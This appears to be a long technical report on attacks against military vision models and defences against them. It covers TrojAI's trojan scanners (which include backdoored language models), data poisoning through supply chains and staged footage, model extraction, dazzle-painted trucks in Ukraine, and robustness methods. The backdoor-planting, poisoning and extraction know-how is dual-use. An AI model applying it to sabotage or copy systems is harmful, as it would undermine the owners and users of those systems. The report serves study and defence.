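IARPA presented TrojAI to researchers in February 2019 and work began in 2020. The aim was software that could check a finished model for trojans without its training data, because agencies often get models from vendors or public collections and never see that data. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing trojans.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran most of the tests. Over the programme, the test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights. In a typical round, NIST published one set of models for practice and kept the others secret. Research teams submitted a scanner, a program that takes a model and returns the probability that it contains a trojan. NIST ran each scanner on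 its own machines with no internet connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Keeping the test models secret prevented researchers from examining them by hand, which would not have tested automatic inspection.

In the early rounds the models classified traffic signs and the trigger was usually a coloured polygon. NIST made the task harder by using triggers that worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. It also put polygons on signs where they had no effect, so that a model learned the combination of sign and trigger. Some triggers were colour filters applied to the whole image.

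For object detectors, a trigger could add a false box, move a box, change its label or delete it. In one example, the model missed a zebra with a trigger patch but still found the other zebras in the picture. This is the closest parallel to hiding one vehicle in a convoy. But only 918 of the 19,264 models were object detectors, so most of the programme's evidence comes from other kinds of model.

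### Two ways to look for a trojan

Most of the successful scanners used weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model on an image. The scanner learns what to look for from examples of clean and trojaned models. This method is fast and works best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a trojan become too faint to detect.

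Weight analysis is easier when the attacker started from a public model, because the scanner can compare the weights with the originals. This comparison could help armed forces that receive a fine-tuned version of a well-known detector, but it would not help if the public model already contained the trojan.

Trigger inversion uses the same kind of search as an evasion attack. For each label, the scanner searches for a small change that makes the model give that label to many different images. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the scanner reports a probable trojan, and the change it found should resemble the trigger. Reese and colleagues judge that this was arguably the more successful method, especially for larger models, but it takes far more computing. Many versions also assume that the trigger is a compact patch, which was not true of the colour filters used as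 triggers.

### Scores across the rounds

In the early rounds, NIST scored scanners by cross-entropy. If a scanner gives probability *p* that a model has a trojan, the penalty is −ln *p* when it has one and −ln(1 − *p*) when it does not. Answering 0.5 every time gives an average penalty of 0.69, and NIST set the target at half that, 0.345. In the February 2021 round, a team that included Purdue and Rutgers universities beat the target, while another team made many submissions without coming close.

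This measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. A scanner that gives a clean model a 99% chance of having a trojan gets a penalty of 4.6 for that model alone. Teams therefore spent much of their time adjusting probabilities, and the programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

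The researchers also tested some scanners on trojans that were unusual for their round. A trigger is weak if it often fails to produce the wrong answer.

| Models inspected | Usual result (ROC-AUC) | Harder case | Result in the harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers of Android malware, 2023 | 0.87 for the best existing method | The hardest type of attack | 0.62 |
| Models that answer questions about a text, 2023 | Varied between submissions | Weak triggers | Median fall of less than 0.05 |
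| Language models, April 2024 | 1.0 for each of the top four teams | Weak triggers | About 0.5 for the worst of the four |

The perfect scores came from a test set of only 12 models. Weak triggers are probably less of a worry for a detector that searches for vehicles, because a crew that wants to stay hidden needs the trigger to work in nearly every frame. A weak trigger could be enough for an attacker who needs only one failure among thousands of attempts.

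Scanners often did poorly on models from other rounds. Those submitted in December 2020 did not work well on the February 2021 models. By February, some scanners from the Purdue and Rutgers team also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December ones, but the teams had already seen published models from both earlier rounds. NIST could also test only a limited variety of models. For the February round, the researchers estimated about 900 million possible combinations of settings, and they could analyse about 300 models.

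If trojans are rare, a buyer scanning models for them would also get mostly false alarms, as in a wide search for launchers. About half of NIST's models had trojans, but the share in real supply chains is presumably much smaller. If one model in 1,000 had a trojan, a scanner that caught 90% of trojans and wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would flag about 110 clean models for each trojan it caught.

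### False alarms, failed removal and the final conclusions

TrojAI had problems with false alarms throughout. Some clean models had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and a small change could exploit these shortcuts just as a trigger exploits a trojan. The researchers called these weaknesses natural trojans. They matter to buyers because an opponent can exploit them without touching the training data. Shaya's radar models had learned such a shortcut from the background.

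Removing a trojan proved harder than finding one. One method, selective amnesia, retrains the model on random labels until it has forgotten both the trojan and its proper task, then teaches it the task again from a small set of correct examples. To compare such methods the programme used a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (accuracy afterwards ÷ accuracy before)

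Suppose a trigger works 95% of the time and the model's ordinary accuracy is 90%. A repair that cuts the trigger's success to 5% and accuracy to 81% removes 94.7% of the trigger's success and keeps 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.947 × 0.9, or about 0.85. Another repair that leaves accuracy at 90% but lets the trigger work 14% of the time also scores about 0.85. A force that fears one hidden launcher would prefer the first repair, and one that scans large areas for ordinary vehicles might prefer the second. If a model has no trojan, a repair has nothing to remove and can only make the model worse.

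Reese and colleagues conclude that finding trojans is feasible but not simple, and that nobody can yet remove one with certainty while keeping the model's normal performance. A scanner developed for one kind of model needed substantial work before it could handle another. Combining scanners from several teams gave better test results than combining scanners from one team, but the advantage was less reliable on the models held back for a final check. Reese and colleagues regard large language models as an unsolved security problem because there are too many possible inputs to search. They recommend that organisations have models tested by an AI red team or a certification body, check where their data and models come from, and monitor the models during use.

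### Where military supply chains are exposed

Armed forces depend on outsiders for much of what goes into a detector. Some public image collections are spread over many internet domains. When a domain's registration expires, anyone can buy it and replace the images stored there, and developers who download the collection later would train on the replacements. Commercial satellite images also pass through a company's storage before they reach an army, so an intruder there could alter them. If the army has its own images of the same places, comparing them with a sample of the company's images could reveal such changes.

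People who label training images can sabotage a model without altering the images. Researchers have made natural features, such as a red car or a person wearing glasses, act as triggers by giving wrong labels to some of the training images that contain them. An outside contractor or a dishonest employee could do the same. Having a second person label a random sample would catch careless errors but could easily miss a small number of deliberate ones.

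Fine-tuning a public pretrained model may not remove a backdoor, since early research found that one could survive further training for a new task. Researchers have also shown that people can be tricked into downloading a tampered model if its name closely resembles a trusted one. Smith and Ingram recommend cryptographic checksums, which confirm that a file has not changed since its publisher released it. Checksums don't protect against a dishonest publisher or one whose own training data was poisoned.

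Engineers store a model's weights with less precision to fit it on a drone's computer. Laboratory studies, some on object detectors, have produced backdoors that this compression activates. Testing the full-size model would miss such a backdoor, so testers need to examine the compressed version that the drone will run.

Battlefield footage is the source of training data that an opponent can influence without any intrusion. The National Academies warn that an opponent can use camouflage, concealment and deception to bias or poison training data. In a hypothetical case, an army puts the same conspicuous mark on all its decoys and lets enemy drones film them. Enemy analysts correctly label them as decoys. The retrained detector may learn that the mark means "decoy", and the army then paints it on a real launcher. Checking the labels would not help, because they are all correct.

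The army that stages the scenes can't know which footage its opponent will use, when the opponent will retrain its detector or whether someone will notice the mark. The method is slow and may fail. But frequent retraining, which helps a detector keep up with new paint and decoys, also gives the attacker more chances. The National Academies describe this as an unavoidable trade-off between rapid updates and protection from manipulated data. A sensible precaution would be to test each new version on scenes the attacker could not have staged.

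### Capturing, stealing or copying a model

How an attacker extracts a model determines whether they get the model itself or only a useful imitation, and whether the owner is likely to find out.

| Route | What the attacker may get | Main difficulty | What the owner may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured hardware | The exact weights, or unlimited answers if the memory is locked | Recovering a working device and reading its memory | That a device is missing |
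| Intrusion into a network | The exact weights, perhaps with the training data | Getting past the owner's security | Possibly nothing |
| Repeated queries | An approximate copy | Getting enough answers | Unusual activity, if the owner keeps records |

An attacker can learn a lot about a model from its answers alone. The toy model has 10,001 unknown numbers, made up of 10,000 weights and one constant. An attacker who sees the exact confidence *p* can turn it back into a score with the formula *s* = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Each answer then gives one equation, and 10,001 suitably chosen images are enough to work out every weight. A real detector has far more weights and a more complex structure, so the attacker instead collects its answers to many images and trains another model to reproduce them.

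An attacker who has a model's exact weights faces a white-box problem instead of a black-box one. In the toy example, an attacker who sees only scores needs about 10,000 queries to find the best change to one image, while one who has the weights needs a single calculation. The attacker can also test patterns in private as often as necessary, instead of relying on patterns made for another model to transfer. Printing, distance and weather still make the patterns less effective.

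The training data is also worth stealing. The National Academies point out that just seeing it gives an opponent an important tool for working out how to make the system fail. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct part of the data from the model. Smith and Ingram describe recognisable faces recovered from a facial-recognition model, and a military model might reveal which vehicles or places its owner has filmed.

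The National Academies found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with the usual protections. This is convincing for a model on a guarded network, but less so for one on a cheap drone that comes down behind enemy lines. The National Academies add that an attack developed on a more accessible model may still transfer. Retraining makes a stolen copy less useful, because the attacker again has to rely on transfer to the newer version. The National Academies also suggest considering "battle reserve" models, presumably versions kept out of use until a war so that an opponent can't study them.

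### Laboratory results and real incidents

In laboratories, researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers and object detectors, poisoned training sets with images that look normal, and copied models using their outputs. In *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021), Strom, a US Marine Corps officer, compared poisoning with evasion because he wanted the military to learn how to deceive an opponent's AI, but he tested both on simulated data.

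Real incidents have mostly involved ordinary malware or misuse of access. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository, that could run an attacker's code when loaded. Similar files were still turning up a year later. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. Researchers at the security company Wiz gained access to customers' private models through flaws in services run by SAP and Hugging Face, and an attacker could have stolen the models the same way.

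Reese and colleagues state that hidden triggers are not currently seen outside research, and that running TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attack. None of the real incidents they describe involves an opponent poisoning a military vision model, planting a trojan in one or extracting one. Public evidence of such attacks on fielded military systems is therefore missing, although Reese and colleagues consider the threat serious.

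Secrecy explains some of the gap. A well-made trojan does nothing until someone uses the trigger, and an army that had read the weights from a captured drone would have good reason to keep quiet. Attackers may also have easier options. Smith and Ingram argue that someone who already has access to a system can often do more with a conventional cyberattack, for example by slowing it down or flooding it with false alarms. A trojan is worth the extra trouble mainly when the attacker needs the owner to keep trusting a system that seems to work normally until the trigger appears.

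## Paint, tyres and decoys in the war in Ukraine

Russian crews have tried to fool Ukrainian machine vision with paint and old tyres. Neither requires a computed pattern or access to the opponent's model or training data. Both are well documented in photographs, but there is hardly any public evidence of whether they work.

### Striped trucks and the Hornet drone

At the end of May 2026, photographs began to circulate of a Russian KamAZ truck covered in black and white stripes. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, traces the news to a 30 May report by Defense Express, a Ukrainian publication on military technology. Two days later, Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described pictures of KamAZ and Ural trucks in two designs, one with fairly straight stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes.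 Both designs covered most of the vehicle, including the tyres.

These photographs show that the paint exists, but not how many trucks have it or who ordered it. The Russian site www1.ru, in *“Zebra” vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), linked the stripes to the Hornet, an American-made attack drone, citing only "available information". The timing is consistent with that link, as Ukraine had stepped up drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of a report in The Telegraph, reports a fourfold rise in such strikes between February and May.

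The Hornet is made of polystyrene and reportedly costs between $4,600 and $6,000. Its software, trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian vehicles, can flag an object. Once the operator selects it, the drone completes the attack with the kind of terminal guidance already described. Some experts think the drone can also find and strike a target with no human involvement. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's military technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

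Other vehicles have since appeared in unusual colours. Infobae, in a Spanish translation of an article from The Economist, reports high-contrast patterns on some Russian drones, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptor drones. Russian military trucks in occupied territory have changed from blue to orange. Petro Andriushchenko, who heads a Ukrainian centre that studies the occupation, said the cause might be an attempt to confuse AI or simply a shortage of blue paint. TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір* adds that nobody has confirmed a link between the new colour and drones.

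### Why stripes might work without a computation

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the obvious cues for a detector of Russian trucks would include forest green and the "Z" symbol. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the stripes make a truck look unlike those in the detector's training data. If the detector's confidence then falls below its threshold, the drone flies on.

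Nothing suggests that the Russian crews used a detection model to design their stripes, as the makers of adversarial camouflage do. Their paint is simply unusual, so it requires no knowledge of the model and may affect any detector trained on ordinary green trucks. But nobody can predict the effect. The detector's confidence score may fall a lot or hardly at all, and the detector may label the truck as something else.

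The closest measurements of how painted stripes affect detectors come from control tests in the trials of computed patterns. A random pattern on a car roof greatly reduced average precision in Woo and Lee's edited photographs, but an ordinary design hid hardly any vehicles from one of Shrestha and colleagues' detectors. Neither experiment used a truck striped all over, so the effect of such stripes could be large or almost nonexistent.

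Developers could make a detector more tolerant of strange paint, but De Cubber points out that they have reason to keep military detectors narrow. A model trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. A detector narrow enough to ignore unfamiliar civilian vehicles may therefore also miss disguised military ones.

Like many computed patterns, the stripes are conspicuous to a person watching the video. Newdick adds that Ukraine could train drones to find Russian trucks by the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. He thinks the stripes are meant to prevent detection by a drone searching on its own, not to stop an attack already under way. A tracker that follows an object by its appearance might even follow a truck with strong stripes more easily than a plain green one.

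Stripes should also do little against a thermal camera. Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, noted that an operator using one might not notice them. Fast Company (2026) calls the paint useless against such cameras. That is probably too strong, because white paint absorbs less sunlight than dark green and the panels may warm unevenly, but the engine and exhaust would still show. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) includes a comment from the British defence institute RUSI that leaves open whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage. The effect also depends on the quality of the sensors and on how the drone combines their images.

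### Eight Marines who evaded a detector

The best-known test of improvised deception took place in the United States. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes it in *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises it. The detector tested came from Squad X, a DARPA programme. According to DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019), the programme aimed to give infantry squads AI systems as partners. One task was to sense people approaching a squad.

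Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, according to Business Insider, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and the engineers challenged the Marines to touch it undetected. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and carried it in front of him. Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story, said of the eight Marines that "not a single one got detected".

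Somersaulting put a visible human body into a posture missing from the training data, much as stripes give a truck an unfamiliar surface. The box and the tree instead hid the body, so the detector had little to recognise. A human sentry would have been suspicious of a moving box with giggling coming from inside, even without recognising a person.

The story is an official's recollection, and Business Insider and Task & Purpose both took it from Scharre's book. It also covers only eight attempts, and a detector that caught 31% of such approaches would still miss eight in a row about one time in 20, if the attempts were independent. The account gives no result for Marines who walked up normally on the seventh day, so it is unclear how well the detector worked when nobody was trying to fool it. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023. The story is still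 good evidence that people with no knowledge of a model's weights can find its gaps within a day, especially if they have spent the previous week supplying its training data.

### Tyres on bombers and painted outlines

From about August 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers and strike aircraft with rows of old tyres on their wings. An image of a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels air base on 28 August also shows tyres on top of the fuselage. The War Zone suggested early on that Russia wanted to confuse missiles and drones that recognise a target by comparing images.

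Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, discussed the example during a conversation about AI at CSIS in September 2024. She said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats this as confirmation of what the tyres were for, but her reported words support only the narrower claim that tyres can make models fail. She gave no figure, named no model and described no case of a missile missing an aircraft because of tyres.

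A missile that compares images may match what its camera sees to a stored picture, as the trackers on attack drones do, rather than work like a detector. Tyres change the target's outline, which can spoil the match. An attacker with a recent satellite photograph could store a picture that includes the tyres, which should be much quicker than retraining a detector.

RFE/RL reports that Russia has also painted outlines of submarines and aircraft on its bases to draw missiles on to empty concrete. A flat outline might fool a camera directly overhead, but it has no height and casts no shadow, so a view from the side or a radar image should expose it. RFE/RL does not report any missile hitting one of these outlines.

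Decoy drones are much better documented, but those that Russia sends with its attack drones are designed mainly to fool radar. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026), a former fighter in Ukraine describes the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, which carry a lens that reflects radar waves strongly enough to make them look like armed Shahed drones. He cites media reports that about half the drones in such attacks were decoys. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, whereas a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times as much as the attacker, but one who uses Ukraine's $2,500 Sting interceptor drone spends a quarter as much.

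Maurin hypothesises that decoys aimed at machine vision may work while they are new to an automated classifier, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label known fakes correctly. He writes that the effect on classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". That admission is more credible because he runs a company that develops decoys and so has a commercial interest in them.

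### Dazzle-painted ships in the First World War

The striped trucks resemble the "dazzle" ships of 1917 and 1918, when Britain painted thousands of merchant ships in high-contrast patterns, but those patterns were meant to make a submarine captain misjudge a ship's type, speed and direction. He had to aim his torpedo at where the ship would be. A drone can correct its course until impact, so a mistaken first estimate of direction hardly matters.

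The ships are still a useful comparison because the British Admiralty analysed losses in 1918, although its figures conflicted.

| British ships | Dazzle-painted | Not painted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked, as a share of sailings | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Sunk, as a share of ships hit by torpedoes | 43% | 54% |
| Struck amidships, as a share of ships hit | 41% | 52% |
| Ships over 5,000 tons | 38% | 13% |

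Submarines attacked painted ships more often than others, but painted ships were less likely to sink when hit. If the same share of attacks hit in both groups, the chance of a sinking per sailing would be almost the same, proportional to 1.47 × 0.43 = 0.63 for painted ships and 1.12 × 0.54 = 0.60 for the others. But dazzle was meant to reduce the share of attacks that hit, and these figures don't include that share.

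The last row shows that the painted ships were also larger, and a larger ship may be easier to see and harder to sink whatever its colour. *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception* calls the Admiralty's analysis inconclusive for this reason, and because other military practices changed during the war.

Fast Company finds clearer evidence in American figures compiled by Harold Van Buskirk. Between March and November 1918, 78 unpainted American merchant ships of more than 2,500 tons were sunk, against 18 painted ones. But loss rates can't be calculated without the number of voyages in each group. If unpainted ships made about four times as many voyages, both groups were sunk at about the same rate.

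Yearly totals of ships hit don't show whether dazzle paint protected them. *Dazzle camouflage* (Lovell, Sharman and Meese, 2024) gives the number of Allied ships hit as 1,523 in 1916, 3,725 in 1917 and 1,649 in 1918. The rise coincided with a threefold increase in submarine activity, and historians usually credit the later fall to convoys. Nobody ran a controlled comparison during the war.

To test the illusion itself, Lovell and colleagues showed 16 people pictures of a model of the liner *Mauretania*, in plain grey or one of five patterns, and asked them to turn an icon to match the ship's direction. A pattern of regular circles, drawn as if on a slanted surface, shifted the perceived direction by about 10 degrees. People made a larger error with every version, including plain grey. They saw ships travelling within about 30 degrees of the horizon as moving parallel to it. These results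 contradict Fast Company's claim that the painted lines caused that error.

In simulated torpedo attacks, dazzle seemed likely to help only fast ships, and only against submariners less prone to the horizon error. Meese and Strong (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, which reanalysed an early experiment with model ships. Leo Blodgett had reported errors of up to about 60 degrees, but the reanalysis put the twist from the paint at only about 7 degrees and the horizon error at 19 to 23.

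### Missing evidence on hit rates

Nobody has published hit rates for striped and plain trucks. Tochnyi, a group that analyses open sources, geolocated 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, according to Vesti.bg, but this figure only counts strikes, and it covers the month before most of the photographs. To measure the effect of the paint, an analyst would need to know how many trucks of each kind used the same roads in the same period, how many the drones' software flagged, how many the drones attacked and how many they hit. The records would also need to separate trucks found by software from those found by a person.

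The two armies each hold part of the information needed to work out how often the paint fails. Ukrainian units may have recordings of their drones' flights, but only Russian units know how many trucks got through. Neither army has a reason to publish what it knows. Videos of burning striped trucks would show that the paint sometimes fails, but not how often.

Even good counts could mislead. Suppose a tenth of the trucks on a road have stripes, and drones strike 130 trucks in a month. If the paint does nothing, about 13 of those would be striped, though chance could easily make it anything from 6 to 20. If the paint cut a truck's risk by a third, about 9 would be striped, which is well within that range. Commanders might also paint the trucks that travel the most dangerous roads first, which would make the paint look less effective than it is, just as ship size may have distorted the Admiralty's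 figures.

A trial away from the front would be easier. Researchers could film the same truck before and after painting, from the same heights and in the same light, and run several detectors on both films. That would measure the effect on detection, though not on a drone's chance of hitting the truck.

### New paint, new images, new model

A new pattern probably helps only until the opponent's detector can recognise it. The opponent has to notice the pattern, collect and label pictures of it, retrain the detector, check that it still recognises ordinary trucks and avoids civilian ones, and load the new version on to its drones. Humphreys told RFE/RL that retraining would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the crews could change the pattern and the opponent would have to start again.

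Newdick notes that developers can speed up some of that work by training models in a digital environment, where they could put stripes on computer-generated trucks without waiting for thousands of photographs. They could also vary the stripes at random, in the hope that the detector learns to ignore paint altogether. Newdick doubts that anyone knows how hard it would be to cover every possible pattern. He relates this to Moore's concern that programmers might spend a lot of time on a fix that becomes useless when the next pattern appears.

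How much protection a painted pattern gives depends on how fast an army can paint its vehicles and how fast its opponent can update its vision model. In a hypothetical case, an army needs 5 days to paint its whole fleet of trucks, and its opponent sees the first painted truck at once and fields an updated model 14 days later. If the paint hides trucks completely from the old model and not at all from the new one, the whole fleet is hidden from day 5 to day 14, which is 9 days. If the opponent needs only 6 days to update its model, the whole fleet is hidden for 1 day.

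Trucks painted early also get some protection before the rest are ready. If the army paints at a steady rate, an average of half the fleet is covered during the first 5 days, which is equivalent to 2.5 days of cover for the whole fleet. The table adds these 2.5 days to the days of full cover.

| Days the opponent needs to update | Days of full cover | Total cover, in days for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
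| 14 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.6 |

An opponent that updates its model in 4 days fields the new one before the army has painted its last trucks. To stay covered all the time, the army would have to finish painting each new pattern before the opponent has learned the previous one. If painting takes 5 days, this is possible only when an update takes at least 10, because each pattern has to last through its own painting and the next one's. At exactly 10 days, the army would be painting continuously. It could gain time by painting the trucks out of sight and sending them out together, since the opponent's 14 days would then begin only when the whole fleet was ready.

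No public figures show how long either side takes to adapt. Newdick described both the straight stripes and the swirling design on 1 June, two days after the first report, so the swirls were probably not a response to a retrained model, although RFE/RL suggested that they might already be a successor to the stripes. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting too, but declined to give details. In The Economist's July article, Brave1 claimed that Ukraine was adapting faster. This is plausible, since a software update can reach many drones at once, but Brave1 is responsible for the adapting and gave no times or test results.

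The calculation also holds only if no person looks at the picture. A person doesn't need retraining to recognise a striped truck, and The Economist's article reported that humans still piloted most combat drones remotely. The paint could therefore give its 9 days of cover only against drones that find trucks with software, and it could make the trucks easier for human pilots to see.

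## Making vision systems harder to fool

Retraining a detector on pictures of striped trucks repairs a weakness after an opponent has used it. Researchers have also looked for defences against changes that nobody has tried yet. Most of their methods alter the model or the way it processes an image. Armed forces can also check the model's output against other frames, other sensors and human judgement, without changing the model.

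### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst version of it that the training program can find within a limit. As a formula, the program looks for

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ*, with size at most *ε*, of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the weights of the model *f*, *L* for the loss, *x* for a training image with true label *y*, and *δ* for the change to the image. The inner maximum is an evasion attack that the developers run against their own model. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the attacked images.

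*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used a ten-step attack for adversarial training. The attack starts from a small random change to the image. Each step then moves every pixel by up to 2/255 of the range from black to white, in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than 8/255, or about 3%. With the attack, each training step takes nine times as much computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarial training gives no guarantee, because ten steps may still miss the worst input, and that its users can only measure the result with the attacks they know.

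Researchers compare models on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in a thousand classes. The best ranked results below come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), and the other recent ones come from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026).

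| Test and limit per pixel | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust ranked model | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Huang and colleagues | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust ranked model | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Huang and colleagues | 76.3% | 56.4% |

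Models have become much harder to fool on CIFAR-10, but this took tens or hundreds of millions of artificial training pictures. The top-ranked model comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which filtered out small variations in the internal signals of a model that others had already trained this way.

Making a model robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. At the limits in the table, the average drop in accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

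Whether the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures is worth it depends on how often an opponent attacks. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right. If every attack defeats it, the most robust model makes fewer errors overall once the opponent alters more than about 7% of the pictures. On ImageNet, where the best ordinary model reaches 91%, the threshold is about 16%. Those figures count every error equally. An army might accept the loss even if far fewer pictures were altered, because an opponent will alter the ones that matter most.

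More computing power alone is unlikely to make vision systems impossible to fool. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors. In their small test, people also agreed with the original label on only about 90% of the attacked pictures, partly because the attack had changed some pictures so much that the label no longer fitted.

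The pixel changes allowed in these tests are also much smaller than those an army would make with print or paint. A patch or a white stripe on a dark green truck can change a pixel by half its range or more, compared with the 3% used in training. Developers can train on patches instead, but *IPG* (2025) explains that this is hard for detectors because objects can appear anywhere in the picture, so there are too many possible placements to compute a new patch at every training step.

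### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the image hardly alters the set of noisy copies, so it can swing only a few votes. This gives a certified radius, a size of change below which no attack can alter the answer. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let *p* be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. The usual formula, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, is

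*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. For *p* = 99% it is 2.33, and for 50% it is 0. To overturn the vote, an attacker has to push the winning label's share down to 50%. Starting from 99%, that takes a shift of at least 2.33 standard deviations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

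The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 colour values. If each changes by 0.5, the size is √(7,500 × 0.25), or about 43, which is 37 times the radius. The guarantee would cover a change of 0.5 to at most five colour values, fewer than the six in two pixels. Painted stripes across a truck are also too large a change for the guarantee to cover.

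Stronger noise does not solve this. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepts a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the owner can be 99.9% sure only that *p* is at least 99.93%, which gives a Φ⁻¹ of about 3.2. Covering a change of 43 would then take noise of more than 13, which would completely hide a picture whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

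Certification also takes a lot of computing. For ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* passes the copies through a noise-removing model with 552 million weights and a classifier with 305 million. Certifying every frame of a video at 30 frames a second would take 300,000 passes through both models each second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims to certify nearly ten times faster by treating the model as linear near each image, so its guarantee presumably depends on how accurate that approximation is.

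Researchers report certified accuracy at a given radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) defines this as the share of test images that the method labels correctly, without abstaining, and with a certified radius larger than the given one. The correctness requirement matters because, as Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is right. If a model confidently labels a launcher as a truck, the certificate guarantees only that it will keep doing so when the image changes slightly.

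Brau and colleagues favour a way to get a certificate that takes less computation, needing only a single pass through the model. Developers must know the model's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the score can change for a change of size 1 in the input. The toy model from the first section has 10,000 weights of size 0.01, so its constant is √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. Its score is 0.6 and the 50% threshold is a score of 0, so no change smaller than 0.6 ÷ 1 = 0.6 can hide the target. The attack that hid it changed every pixel by 0.01, which is a change of size 1.

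For a deep network, multiplying the constants of all its steps usually gives a number so large that the certificate is useless. Developers therefore have to build and train the network so that no step can amplify a change. Even then, the certificate still covers only changes up to a certain total size, and a large patch exceeds that limit.

### Masking defences with a guarantee against patches

A defence against patches can set a limit on the area an attacker may change, rather than on the amount of change. PatchCleanser, a published method for models that label whole images, runs the model repeatedly with a mask over a different part of the image each time. It places the masks so that any patch up to a set size falls under at least one of them.

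Suppose a model correctly labels a picture of a stop sign under every possible pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. A program covers the patched picture with one mask at a time, trying every position. One of these masks hides the whole patch, and the model still labels that picture "stop", so if all the pictures with one mask get the same label, it must be "stop". If the labels disagree, the program adds a second mask, in every position, to each picture in the minority. A picture whose first mask hides the patch keeps the label "stop" throughout, while a picture with a wrong label loses it when the second mask hides the patch. The program can therefore tell the two apart, whatever the patch looks like.

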